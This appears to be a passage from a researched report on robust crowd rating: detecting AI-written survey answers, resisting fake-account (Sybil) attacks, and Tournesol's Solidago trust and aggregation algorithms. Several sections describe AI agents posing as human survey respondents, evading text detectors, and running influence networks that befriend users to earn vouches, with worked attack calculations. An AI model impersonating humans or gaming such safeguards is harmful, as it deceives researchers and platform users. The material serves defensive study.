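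Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning in 2022 for such cases. It trains a model to predict how each individual rater in a dataset would label a new comment. The developer then chooses the jury's makeup, for example by reserving half the seats for women. The software draws matching raters, predicts their verdicts and combines them, repeating the draw many times so that the result doesn't depend on one random selection. When practitioners chose their own juries in a field evaluation, 14% of the classifications changed.

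This makes the choice of whose judgement counts explicit, but somebody still has to make it. The jurors' judgements are also predictions. If a rater labelled only a few comments, the model has to infer much of that person's opinion from people who seem similar, which may erase some of the differences it is supposed to preserve.

Later projects have kept more of the disagreement between raters. DICES, a 2023 dataset of conversations with chatbots, records each rater's safety verdict, age group, gender and ethnicity. In 2025 the research competition Learning with Disagreements scored systems separately on how well they predicted the spread of raters' answers and each rater's answers.

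Ghafouri and colleagues argue that recorded differences between raters don't always reflect different values. People often answer without having an opinion, make one up on the spot, or read the same question in different ways, so developers should find out whether an answer expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They can partly check this by repeating questions. A rater who gives the same minority answer weeks apart probably means it, whereas one who keeps switching is adding mostly noise. Dawid-Skene can't distinguish between the two from only one answer per rater per item.

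### Raters who submit AI-written answers

Paid raters can now ask a chatbot to do the work. If many consult similar models, their errors will be correlated, as if they had copied one another, and this distorts the results of both Dawid-Skene and ordinary peer prediction.

Estimates of how common AI use is in online surveys vary enormously, partly because they measure different things. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between people who get help from a chatbot, AI agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that keep up an account on a survey platform with no human involved. They were responding to the political scientist Sean Westwood, who had built an autonomous AI respondent and called such systems a potentially existential threat to online surveys. They argue that passing one survey's checks is much easier than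 surviving for months on a platform that monitors its members. One member of the team works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for survey participants who got help with their answers. In July and August 2025 they paid 250 Americans to answer questions about drones and privacy, and recorded when participants copied or pasted text. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted as many times as there were open-ended questions, or admitted to using AI. On the standard version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

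Neither figure is precise. The 8% is four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. On Mechanical Turk, some participants may have said they used AI because they were clicking at random, and the 41% who came from closely related internet addresses may not have been separate people. Still, the gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance.

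Autonomous agents seem to be much rarer. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, found agents in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer everywhere else. Even the detected responses looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and built the detector, which correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by humans in a test. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't released the tool to them. That objection is fair, and the test covered only five kinds of agent.

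Many researchers rely on their own judgement to spot AI-written answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowds. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, most often from the writing style or unusually fast completion. Fast completion may be a poor clue, because suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study took a median of about ten minutes, against six for everyone else. That difference was not statistically significant, however.

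Software that looks for signs of AI in the text of an answer works well only against low-effort cheating. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tested six detectors on answers from three real surveys and AI-written imitations. A detector's score was how often it rated a random AI response as more suspicious than a random human one, so guessing would score 50%. When a model answered each question from scratch, the best detectors scored 79–93%, depending on the survey. When an agent imitated a particular person throughout the survey, the best detector for each setting averaged only 61%.

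Wang and colleagues did better by looking at all of a respondent's answers together. Agents tend to answer more of the optional questions, write answers of similar length and avoid very short replies. Combining these clues raised the average to 75%. If the threshold is set so that 5% of humans are wrongly flagged, this method catches 28% of the agents. If 80 of 1,000 respondents were agents, it would catch about 22 of them and wrongly flag 46 humans, so about two out of three flags would be false.

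Prevention has had mixed results. Xu and Malkin found no suspected AI use among 50 Prolific participants whom they had asked not to use it, but the drop from 8% could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as replying "yes" to an open-ended question. Xu and Malkin also tested three commercial AI agents in February 2026. Google's Gemini refused every time, and the agents from Anthropic and Perplexity disclosed that they were AI in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. People who want to cheat could presumably find or build agents that complete surveys without disclosing this.

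Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys with written answers. Someone who compares two videos, or two AI answers, may submit only a click, which leaves no text to examine. The organiser can instead record the rater's behaviour on the page, or use a statistical check like the one Zhang and colleagues propose.

AI can also shift the labels of honest raters. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 raters in which showing people an AI model's suggested labels made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's, but didn't make them faster. When the experimenters used those labels to grade AI models, the models scored much higher than when graded against labels from people who had seen no suggestions. On some labels, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56.

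## Limiting the influence of fake accounts

The checks described so far are meant to catch bad answers, and most of them depend on each account belonging to a different person. A Sybil attack, in which one person runs many accounts, violates that condition.

Using many fake accounts to gain influence is called a Sybil attack. The term comes from a 2002 paper by the computer scientist John Douceur, who took it from a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. Douceur argued that a network can't realistically rule out such attacks without a central authority that checks identities. An open website often has little more than a sign-up form, so the number of accounts behind a score is a poor guide to the number of people.

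Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) reports that Digg, a relaunched site that ranks links by its users' votes, cut its staff to a small core group in March 2026 after AI agents and automated accounts had undermined its voting. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026), the company said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both its own tools and outside vendors, but "none of it was enough". Digg's chief executive also blamed the difficulty of competing with established platforms.

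Solidago, the software behind Tournesol, lets everyone take part, because a platform that admitted only people it knows would lose most of the crowd. It instead limits how much weight unknown accounts can have. It first gives each account a trust score, then turns that score into a voting right for each video.

### Spreading trust through vouches

Tournesol bases a user's initial trust score on their email address. Some organisations control their addresses tightly enough that one person can't easily get a hundred of them. Hoang and colleagues give the World Health Organization's who.int as an example of a domain Tournesol would accept, and the free provider proton.me as one it wouldn't. In their paper, users with an accepted address start with a trust score of 1 and everyone else starts at 0. In *Pipeline*, Tournesol's software documentation, the default for accepted users is 0.8, so they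 need a few vouches to reach 1. The examples here use the paper's value.

The email check alone would shut out most of the public, so users can also vouch for one another. An algorithm called LipschiTrust then spreads trust along the vouches by repeating one calculation for every user:

new trust = starting trust + 0.8 × (trust received from vouchers)

The algorithm caps trust scores at 1. Each of the n people a user vouches for receives 1 / (5 + n) of that user's trust. The scores settle quickly, and for 10,000 users, 124 rounds are enough to reach Tournesol's chosen precision.

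The 5 in that fraction is an implicit vouch for nobody, which Hoang and colleagues call the *sink*. It counts as much as five real vouches, and the trust it receives is lost. A fully trusted user who vouches for one person therefore passes on 0.8 × 1/6, or about 0.13.

| People the user vouches for | Trust each of them receives | Total passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.114 | 0.23 |
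| 10 | 0.053 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.76 |

The sink discards some trust so that users have less reason to limit themselves to one vouch. Without it, users would split their trust among the people they vouched for. The first person would get 0.8, and a second vouch would cut that to 0.4. With the sink, a second vouch reduces the amount the first person receives by only 14%.

The drawback is that each vouch adds little trust. To reach a trust score of 1, someone without an accepted email address needs vouches from eight fully trusted people who vouch for nobody else, or from 19 who each vouch for ten people. Vouches from partly trusted people count for even less. If someone with a score of 0.13 vouches for one friend, the friend gets less than 0.02.

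Hoang and colleagues prove that an account has a positive trust score only if a chain of vouches connects it to a user with an accepted email address. Without such a connection, accounts that vouch for one another gain no trust. An attacker therefore needs a link to at least one trusted user, such as a dishonest one or an honest one who vouches carelessly.

Their main theorem limits how much an attacker can do with that foothold. Compare everyone's trust scores with what they would be if one user vouched for nobody. The differences add up to at most four times that user's own trust. (The theorem measures this trust with the user's vouches removed, so people can't raise their own limit by trading vouches with friends.)

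The factor of four comes from the decay. A fully trusted user can pass on at most 0.8 in total, however many accounts they vouch for. Those accounts can pass on at most 0.8 of that, or 0.64, and the next layer at most 0.512. The sum 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … approaches 4, and this limit is the same for any number of fake accounts.

The cap of 1 also limits how much trust a popular user can create. Suppose 100 fully trusted users each vouch only for the same celebrity. Without the cap, the celebrity would have a trust score above 13 and could create up to 53 units of trust by vouching for others. With the cap, the celebrity has a score of 1, like any other fully trusted user, and can create at most 4 units.

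Four is still a lot, because the average video on Tournesol appears in only about 11 comparisons, and some of those come from the same person. One dishonest trusted user with enough fake accounts could probably outweigh all the honest raters of an obscure video. The rule also doesn't punish users who vouch for fake accounts, because their own scores stay the same.

Hoang and colleagues tested Solidago on simulated users, but this was not a demanding test of its protection against fake accounts. All the users with accepted email addresses were honest, and honest users vouched only for other honest users, so no fake account could earn any trust. The theorem is therefore the main evidence for what happens when a fake account does earn trust.

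### Voting rights for accounts without trust

The simplest next step would be to use trust scores as voting weights. But most newcomers have a score of 0, and Tournesol's users wanted their judgements to count for something. Solidago therefore sets aside some extra weight on each video for people with little or no trust:

extra weight = 2 + 0.1 × (total trust of the video's raters)

It then looks for a minimum voting right that uses up exactly this amount. Everyone with a trust score below the minimum gets the minimum, and everyone else gets a voting right equal to their trust score. The minimum can't exceed 1, so an untrusted account never counts for more than a fully trusted one.

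If ten fully trusted users have publicly rated a video, the extra weight is 2 + 0.1 × 10, or 3. If six accounts with zero trust also rate it, each gets a voting right of 0.5. If 3,000 such accounts rate it, each gets 0.001, so their combined weight is still 3, compared with 10 for the trusted users.

| Fully trusted raters | Most weight that zero-trust accounts can have together | Their share of all the weight |
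|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 3 | 2.3 | 43% |
| 10 | 3 | 23% |
| 100 | 12 | 11% |

This protection works well for popular videos but poorly for those that hardly any trusted users have rated. When a video has only one or two trusted raters, a crowd of fake accounts holds most of the weight. How far that weight can move the score depends on the robust averaging that Solidago applies later. Lowering the fixed allowance of 2 would help, but then a new video's first ratings from ordinary newcomers would count for very little.

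Fake accounts can also crowd out honest newcomers. In the example with six untrusted accounts, suppose all six belong to honest people. If 594 fake accounts join, each account's voting right drops from 0.5 to 0.005, and the combined weight of the six honest accounts drops from 3 to 0.03. The total weight is still 3, but the attacker now controls 99% of it. Even one vouch helps a newcomer, because a person with a trust score of 0.13 keeps at least that much weight however many fake accounts join.

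Tournesol lets people rate videos privately, which helps those who want to recommend a video that criticises their employer or government. Private ratings get half the usual weight because, according to Hoang and colleagues, outsiders can't audit them, so an attacker could use them to hide a coordinated campaign.

This forces people who fear retaliation to choose between safety and influence. It can also increase the influence of untrusted accounts. If all ten trusted users in the example rate privately, their combined weight falls to 5 but the extra weight falls only to 2.5, so public ratings from zero-trust accounts can make up a third of the total instead of 23%. A change in a video's public score may still expose someone who rated it privately, because Solidago doesn't offer differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal about one person's data.

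### EigenTrust, phone numbers and proof of personhood

LipschiTrust modifies EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003 to help people on file-sharing networks avoid bad files. Both resemble PageRank, Google's original algorithm for ranking web pages. Under EigenTrust, a user's trust is the share of time that an imaginary walker spends with them. The walker starts at a randomly chosen trusted user, follows vouches at random from person to person, and occasionally starts over.

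EigenTrust doesn't stop the walker from spending a lot of time with one popular user, whose vouches then become very powerful. Hoang and colleagues note that EigenTrust and its many variants don't guarantee a limit on one participant's influence, whereas their cap does. *Flow-based reputation* (2012) simulated Sybil attacks on this family of methods and found that they were more robust when they started with more trusted users or gave less weight to what users reported about one another. However, a system that ignores such reports altogether can't admit anyone new.

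*Sustainable Cooperation in Peer-To-Peer Networks* (2023) argues that even sophisticated global reputation scores can't, in principle, tolerate Sybil attacks. It builds on an alternative, MeritRank, in which each participant works out everyone's reputation from their own position in the network. This makes sense for people deciding whom to trade files with, but it is much less suitable for Tournesol, which has to publish one score for everybody.

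Most large platforms use a blunter method, texting a code to the user's phone. This method depends on phone numbers being scarce, but an industry sells access to them. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what sellers charge for passing such a check. From July 2024 to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The global average for an account on X was about $0.10, which also affects Community Notes because its raters are X users.

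When the Cambridge researchers bought verifications for American Facebook accounts, 21% worked with one large provider and over 90% with another. Even a 21% success rate makes each working account only about five times as expensive. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Governments can therefore make fake accounts more expensive by requiring identification, but this also makes it harder for people to get a phone number anonymously.

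A *proof-of-personhood credential* is meant to show that an account belongs to a human who doesn't already have another one. The best-known provider is World, which scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. In October 2026 it launched tools for banks that combine cryptographic credentials with checks that a live person is present, as Singal reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026). Cryptography can in principle let someone prove to a rating site that they are a person with no other account there, without revealing who they are, though they still have to trust whoever issued the credential.

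Some checks establish that an account's user is human, but not that the person has no other accounts. According to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026), X now asks accounts with suspicious activity to pass a liveness test. This should stop a fully automated account, but one person could pass the test for several accounts unless X also compares the results across accounts.

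In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) consider stronger proof of identity one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive. They also warn that millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric data create privacy risks, criminals can hijack verified accounts, and dissidents and whistleblowers may need anonymity to speak safely. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously and rechecking their identity from time to time.

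People can sell verified accounts too. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a wholesaler that advertises TikTok accounts as having already passed China's real-name check.

| Method | What an attacker needs | Who may be left out | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrust or LipschiTrust | Vouches that lead back to a trusted user | People with few connections on the platform | The operator learns who vouches for whom |
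| Phone verification | Often less than a dollar per account | People without their own phone number | The operator gets a number that may lead to a name |
| Proof of personhood | A hijacked or bought credential for each account | People without documents or access to a scanner, or who refuse a scan | The issuer handles biometric or identity data |

A small platform can reasonably combine these methods. Attackers can get past phone verification too cheaply for it to justify a full vote, but it could still reduce the number of accounts competing for Solidago's extra weight. A personhood credential could give an account some starting trust, as an accepted email address does now, without excluding people who lack a credential.

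### Accounts run by AI agents

Older networks of fake accounts could often be detected because they posted the same text at the same time. Schroeder and colleagues warn that groups of AI agents could avoid this pattern, because each agent can keep a consistent identity and memory, write in its own style and adapt to the people it interacts with. Their paper is largely a forecast, but some of what it describes has since happened.

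Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers covert influence networks that the company removed from its platforms, and all the networks used generative AI in some form. One Russian network invented analysts and journalists and gave them profile photos, biographies and videos with faces that matched the photos. A network based in Israel, with 215 Facebook and 1,044 Instagram accounts, connected an AI model to clusters of automated accounts. These accounts wrote comments that fitted each post and made the network's main pages look popular.

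A September 2026 *Jerusalem Post* summary of a *New York Times* investigation describes agents that also opened the accounts themselves. Groups in China, Iran and Israel used the agents to run thousands of accounts on several platforms. IntelEye, one of the companies involved, said it had bought 10,000 accounts for its agents but only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents had little success in boosting posts. IntelEye denies running influence campaigns and calls the project defensive research, so it may have reasons to play down the results.

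There is evidence against a general increase in fake accounts. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports that the number of fake Russian and Chinese accounts active on X stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country from 2024 to 2026, while the number of posts fell by half. The company concludes that these operators are probably using AI to write better posts rather than to create more accounts. This is compatible with the *Times* investigation, which also covered other platforms and private firms. But all these findings cover only the fake accounts that investigators detected, and the most convincing ones are the most likely to be missing.

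The same problem affects Meta's claim that detection still works. Meta says it found the networks through their behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts, which AI can't easily disguise. This helps explain how Meta caught those networks, but we can't use it to estimate what share it missed.

It also remains unclear whether AI-run campaigns change public opinion, as DiResta notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026). That question matters less for a rating system, because a fake rater only has to submit ratings that the system counts, without persuading anyone or attracting followers. Digg's experience is therefore more worrying for Tournesol than IntelEye's failure to boost posts is reassuring.

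Solidago's voting rights don't depend on spotting AI, so an agent with no vouches has no more influence than a crude bot. But agents could befriend trusted users and earn real vouches. Suppose fifty fully trusted people each vouch for ten accounts, one of which is a different fake for each person. The fifty fake accounts receive a weight of 0.053 each, or 2.7 in total. By vouching for more fakes, they can add at most four times that amount, which would give the attacker about as much weight on any video as thirteen fully trusted people. Tournesol could reduce this risk by asking users to vouch only for people they have met in person, but newcomers who know nobody on the platform would then find it even harder to earn a full vote.

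## Combining scores so that no rater has unlimited influence

Voting rights give each account a weight, but the rule that combines the scores determines how far that weight can move a video's score. Suppose four honest raters give a video 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and a fifth gives it −100. The mean is −19.3, so one rater has made the combined score strongly negative even though the other four scored the video positively. The median is 0.8, and it would still be 0.8 if the fifth rater had given −1,000,000.

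The median also removes the reason to exaggerate, provided that each rater only wants the result to be as close as possible to their own opinion. The rater who said 1.2 would like a higher result, but saying 100 would change nothing because 1.2 is already above the median, and saying anything below 0.8 could only lower the result. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that even a group can't make all its members better off by lying together.

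When the number of raters is even, taking the midpoint of the two middle scores lets a rater gain by exaggerating. If two raters honestly report 0 and 1, the result is 0.5, but the first rater can make it 0 by reporting −1 instead. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* that Moulin's remedy is essentially to add an odd number of fictitious voters.

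### Votes on several numbers at once

When people vote on several numbers at once, such as the shares of a budget or the parameters of a model, each vote is a point in space. The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reported points. A marker would come to rest there if every voter pulled it towards their own point with the same force, regardless of distance. With only one number, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

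A colluding minority of voters can't move the geometric median arbitrarily far, so it is popular for combining data from computers that may be faulty or hostile. But it isn't strategyproof, because a voter can sometimes gain by reporting a false position. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with three voters, one of them extremely far to the right. Each voter pulls the median towards their reported position with equal force, and three equal pulls cancel only when they are 120 degrees apart. One of the other two voters can exploit this by misreporting their position, which brings the result up to 13% closer to what they want.

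They also prove that no fixed limit on the gain from lying holds in every case. The worst cases arise when most opinions lie nearly along one line, as they might in a polarised electorate. A dishonest voter then does best by reporting a position closer to that line than their real one. If everybody does this, the result reflects only the most divisive issue.

The gain from manipulating the vote is limited when there are very many voters and their reports are independent draws from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. The limit is weak if opinions are polarised, and people trying to manipulate a vote may well not report independently.

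When each rater gives several numbers, taking the median of each number separately is strategyproof, meaning that no rater can bring the result closer to their true view by misreporting it. Groups can still gain by coordinating. The result's total distance from the raters' scores can be modestly above the minimum. *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝᵈ* (2025) finds that it is at most about 1.41 times the minimum when each rater gives two numbers, and at most about 1.55 times however many they give. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) proves that, with three or more raters, no strategyproof rule that treats all raters alike has a better worst case than this method.

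Taking a separate median for each item can still produce absurd results. If three people each want to spend a whole budget on a different project, the median for every project is zero, so no project is funded. The geometric median gives each project a third. Solidago avoids this problem because video scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so it can treat each video, and each criterion such as clarity, as a separate vote on one number.

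### Limiting how far each rater can move a score

A plain median doesn't protect a video that has only one rater, because the median is then that rater's score. Most items on a large platform have very few raters. The median can also be fragile when there are many raters. If ten raters give a 0 and ten give a 10, a twenty-first can put the median anywhere in between.

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes a requirement that doesn't depend on an honest majority. A rule is *L-Lipschitz resilient* if removing any one rater changes each item's score by at most L, whatever ratings anyone has given. Ten dishonest raters can then move a score by at most 10 × L. Neither the mean nor the median meets this requirement for any value of L.

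When voting rights differ, the limit is L times the total change in voting rights. Tournesol sets L to 0.1, so a rater with a full vote can move a score by at most 0.1, and an account with a voting right of 0.001 can move it by at most 0.0001.

Solidago gets this guarantee from the *quadratically regularised median*. The ordinary median is the number m with the smallest total distance to the raters' scores. The regularised version adds a penalty for moving away from 0, and minimises

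m² / (2L) + sum of w × |m − x|

where x is a rater's score and w is their voting right. At the minimum, the slope of this expression is zero. The penalty contributes m/L to the slope, each rater below m contributes w, and each rater above m contributes −w. Rearranging gives

m = L × (voting rights above m − voting rights below m)

unless m stops exactly at some rater's score. In physical terms, a spring holds the result at 0 while each rater pulls with a fixed force.

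If five raters with full votes all say 1.0, the result is 0.1 × 5, or 0.5. With ten such raters it reaches 1.0, and adding more doesn't change it because none of them wants a higher score. In the opening example, the four honest raters alone produce 0.4, and the rater who says −100 lowers this to 0.3.

The guarantee holds because adding a rater with voting right w changes the slope by at most w at any point, and the penalty makes the slope rise by at least 1/L for each unit that m increases. The minimum therefore shifts by at most L × w.

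The drawback is that the score now reflects popularity as well as quality. Five people who all consider a video excellent can give it only half the score they think it deserves. This is reasonable if a score of 0 means "not enough evidence", but it puts good videos on obscure subjects at a disadvantage.

The guarantee also weakens when attackers gain voting rights. In the earlier example, where fifty people each vouch for a fake account, an attacker with the weight of thirteen trusted people could move a score by up to 1.3. Votes that honest people lose also count toward the total change in voting rights. If 594 fake accounts crowd out six honest newcomers, the fakes gain about 3 units of weight and the newcomers lose about 3, so the score could move by nearly 0.6 instead of 0.3.

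The regularised median keeps the median's resistance to exaggeration, because a rater above the result already pulls upwards with their full force. Solidago sacrifices some of this resistance by taking uncertainty into account. A rater's pull becomes

w × gap / √(uncertainty² + gap²)

where the gap is the distance between the rater's score and the result. Uncertain scores therefore pull less, which makes sense for honest raters.

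But it also lets people gain influence by exaggerating, although the limit of 0.1 still holds. In the earlier example of someone who has compared only two videos, moving the slider halfway gives the preferred video a score of 0.86 with a downward uncertainty of 2.6, and the person pulls a result of 0 upwards with 31% of their full force. If they move the slider all the way, the score is 5, the uncertainty is 6.3 and the pull rises to 62%.

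### Why Tournesol aims at the 20% quantile

According to its documentation, Tournesol targets the 20% quantile rather than the median for its public scores. A fifth of the weight lies below this value and four fifths above. The lower target is meant to favour videos that almost everyone considers decent over videos that half the raters love and half think are harmful.

Changing the target only requires making the upward pulls weaker. At the 20% quantile, four times as much weight pulls up as pulls down, so the two sides balance if each upward pull has a quarter of the strength:

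m = L × (voting rights above m / 4 − voting rights below m)

In general, the upward pull must be α / (1 − α) times the downward pull, where α is the chosen quantile, at most one half. The formula printed in Solidago's 2024 description swaps the two strengths, so a setting of 0.2 would give the 80% quantile and favour divisive videos. This must be a misprint, because the appendix's proof about quantiles gives the weaker pull to raters above the result, and favouring consensus requires this too.

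Suppose 100 raters with full votes all give one video a score of 1.0. Of these raters, 70 give a second video 2.0 and the other 30 give it −1.0. The regularised median is 1.0 for the first video and 2.0 for the second, so the second ranks higher. The regularised 20% quantile is still 1.0 for the first video but −1.0 for the second, so the second ranks lower.

Solidago's developers tried different quantiles on 484 real videos, each with at least 100 comparisons from at least ten contributors. As expected, the videos whose ranking shifted most were political or dealt with polarising subjects, such as eating meat, but this doesn't show which ranking is better. The rule also doesn't account for why people are unhappy with a video, so a dissatisfied fifth of the raters counts the same whether it is a persecuted minority, an industry lobby or scattered people with unusual taste.

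This asymmetry also helps attackers who want to lower a video's score. If ten trusted users all give a video 1.0, its score is 0.25. The voting-rights formula allows accounts without trust a combined weight of 3 on such a video, so a crowd of them can bring the score down to −0.05. If 100 trusted users have given the video 1.0, the fake accounts can have a combined weight of 12, but the same attack doesn't change the score because the honest raters still exert enough upward force.

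### Putting raters on a common scale

All these calculations assume that a score of 1.0 means the same thing from every rater, but on Tournesol it often doesn't. A rater who pushes the slider to the end can have scores almost six times as large as those of a rater who moves it halfway. Raters' zero points also differ, because the model centres each person's scores on 0, whether that person compares only excellent lectures or only dull ones.

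Allouah and colleagues point out the same problem in scientific peer review, where some reviewers hedge and others reject nearly everything. If a paper has only a few reviewers, whether it is accepted may depend more on their habits than on its quality.

Stretching each rater's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1 limits any one rater's influence, but it makes the results depend on which items each person happened to rate. Suppose everyone agrees that videos A, B, C and D deserve 0, 1, 2 and 4, but half the raters have scored only A, B and C, and the other half only B, C and D. After stretching, C gets 1 from the first half and 1/3 from the second, even though all the raters agree about it.

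| Video | Agreed score | First half, stretched | Second half, stretched | First half after Mehestan | Second half after Mehestan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | – | −0.21 | – |
| B | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| D | 4 | – | 1 | – | 1.46 |

Stretching the scores makes the two halves appear to disagree about B and C. Taking the midpoint of their scores then makes C and D look closer together than B and C, although the real gap between C and D is twice as large. Allouah and colleagues prove that no reasonable rule that adjusts each rater's scores without using anyone else's can reliably recover even a unanimous opinion from partial ratings.

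The Mehestan algorithm starts with the stretched scores and finds pairs of items that two raters have both scored, leaving out any pair to which either rater gave equal scores. The gap between B and C is 0.50 for the first half of the raters and 0.33 for the second half. Each member of the second half therefore counts as a vote to multiply the first half's scores by 0.67, and each member of the first half counts as a vote to multiply them by 1. The average is 0.83, so the algorithm multiplies the first half's scores by that number. By the same method, it multiplies the second half's scores by 1.25, after which both halves have a gap of 0.42 between B and C.

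Mehestan then finds how far to move each rater's scores up or down. The second half's scores for B and C are now 0.42 lower than the first half's, so averaging the votes again moves the first half down by 0.21 and the second half up by 0.21. The two halves then agree on B and C, and the gaps between the four videos have the correct ratio of 1 to 1 to 2. Finally, Mehestan combines the aligned scores using the regularised median.

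A dishonest rater could try to distort other people's scales, so Mehestan can't use an ordinary average for the votes on those scales. It takes the votes' regularised median, moves any vote outside a permitted range around that median to the edge of the range, and averages the results. The range widens as more raters take part. With L at 0.1 and all votes between −1 and 1, eighty raters are enough to guarantee that the result equals the ordinary average. To keep each rater's total influence below L, Mehestan limits their influence in each step to a seventh of L.

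*Robust Sparse Voting* proves two main things about this algorithm. It is L-Lipschitz resilient for any input, and it recovers a unanimous opinion, up to a change of scale, if enough people rate every item and every two raters have a suitable pair of items in common. A sufficient number of raters per item is

(8 / L) × (largest gap / smallest gap)²

where the gaps are the differences between the items' agreed scores, ignoring ties.

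In the example, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so with L at 0.1 the theorem's guarantee requires more than 1,280 raters per video. Tournesol averages about 11 comparisons per video, and many of its users have no videos in common. Mehestan may work with far fewer raters, because the theorem gives a sufficient number rather than a minimum, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it works on Tournesol. Allouah and colleagues also suspect that no Lipschitz-resilient algorithm can reliably recover an opinion shared by a majority but not by everyone.

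A simulation tested Mehestan with 150 voters and 300 items. The honest voters agreed perfectly but used different scales, and each scored only some of the items. Half the voters never scored the best fifth of the items, and the other half never scored the worst fifth. The plain median failed to recover the true scores, and so did stretching each voter's scores before taking the median. Mehestan recovered them once voters scored enough items. When voters scored very few items, stretching worked better than Mehestan because voters had too few items in common for Mehestan to use.

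When dishonest voters were added, Mehestan did poorly without a limit on influence and much better with the limit, L, set to 0.1. The dishonest voters all submitted the same random scores for every item. This is a fairly weak attack, since someone with a real motive would choose their targets.

### From aligned scores to a public number

Mehestan can be slow because it may have to go through every pair of items for every pair of raters. Solidago therefore aligns only a group of calibration users with one another, then fits everyone else's scores to theirs. The calibration users are up to 100 of the most active users with a trust score of at least 0.1. They have unusual influence over what a score means, although each of them is subject to the same kind of limit. A single vouch from a fully trusted user can be enough to meet the trust requirement.

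Solidago also uses only pairs of videos that both users have clearly ranked. A user's ranking is clear if the gap between the two scores is at least twice the sum of their uncertainties. One comparison with the slider at one end isn't enough, because it produces a gap of 10 and the rule requires about 25. This avoids rescaling someone's scores because of noise, but people who have made only a few comparisons will often keep their original scale.

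After aligning the scores, Solidago shifts them all so that the 15% quantile for rated videos is zero. This assumes that 85% of the videos people rate are better than a random YouTube video. Tournesol needs some such assumption because contributors mostly bring in videos they like, while a video without ratings gets a score of 0. Without the shift, an average video on Tournesol would score no higher than one nobody had rated. Solidago's developers chose 15% by judgement, partly because it spread the scores out nicely.

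The aligned scores include extreme values, many of them more than 30 standard deviations from the mean. Solidago measures how far scores typically lie from the centre and divides every score by a distance that covers about 90% of them. It then combines the raters' scores for each video using the regularised quantile and converts the result m into a public score between −100 and 100:

public score = 100 × m / √(1 + m²)

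This formula keeps the order of the videos but compresses the extremes. A result of 0.5 becomes 45, 1 becomes 71 and 5 becomes 98. The table ignores uncertainty and assumes that every rater has a full vote and gives the video 1.0.

| Raters | Regularised median | Public score | Regularised 20% quantile | Public score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 19.6 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 45 | 0.125 | 12 |
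| 10 | 1.00 | 71 | 0.25 | 24 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 71 | 1.00 | 71 |

Tournesol recommends a video only if its public score reaches 20. Solidago's developers chose L partly so that two raters could never get a video recommended, since two full votes give at most 19.6. But that calculation uses the full upward pull of the median. The 20% quantile has only a quarter of that pull, so eight raters reach only 19.6 and a ninth is needed to pass the threshold. The requirement therefore seems to be about three times as strict as the developers' explanation suggests, which improves security but makes it harder for new videos to be recommended.

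The threshold also makes the earlier attack more serious. The fake accounts that lowered a result from 0.25 to −0.05 would take the video's public score from 24 to −5, so Tournesol would stop recommending it.

### Simulated tests and real use

Solidago's developers tested the whole pipeline on simulated communities of 30 users and 50 videos. The trustworthy users had similar but not identical tastes, and the rest judged every video opposite to the shared preference. The developers varied the share of trustworthy users from 1% to 100%, tried four values of L from 0.1 to 3, and repeated each test with 100 random seeds.

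The correlation between Solidago's scores and the true ones rose with the share of trustworthy users. A small L kept the correlation positive even when most users were untrustworthy, but a larger L gave more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy. So no single value of L is best for every platform, and whoever chooses it has to guess how many attackers there will be.

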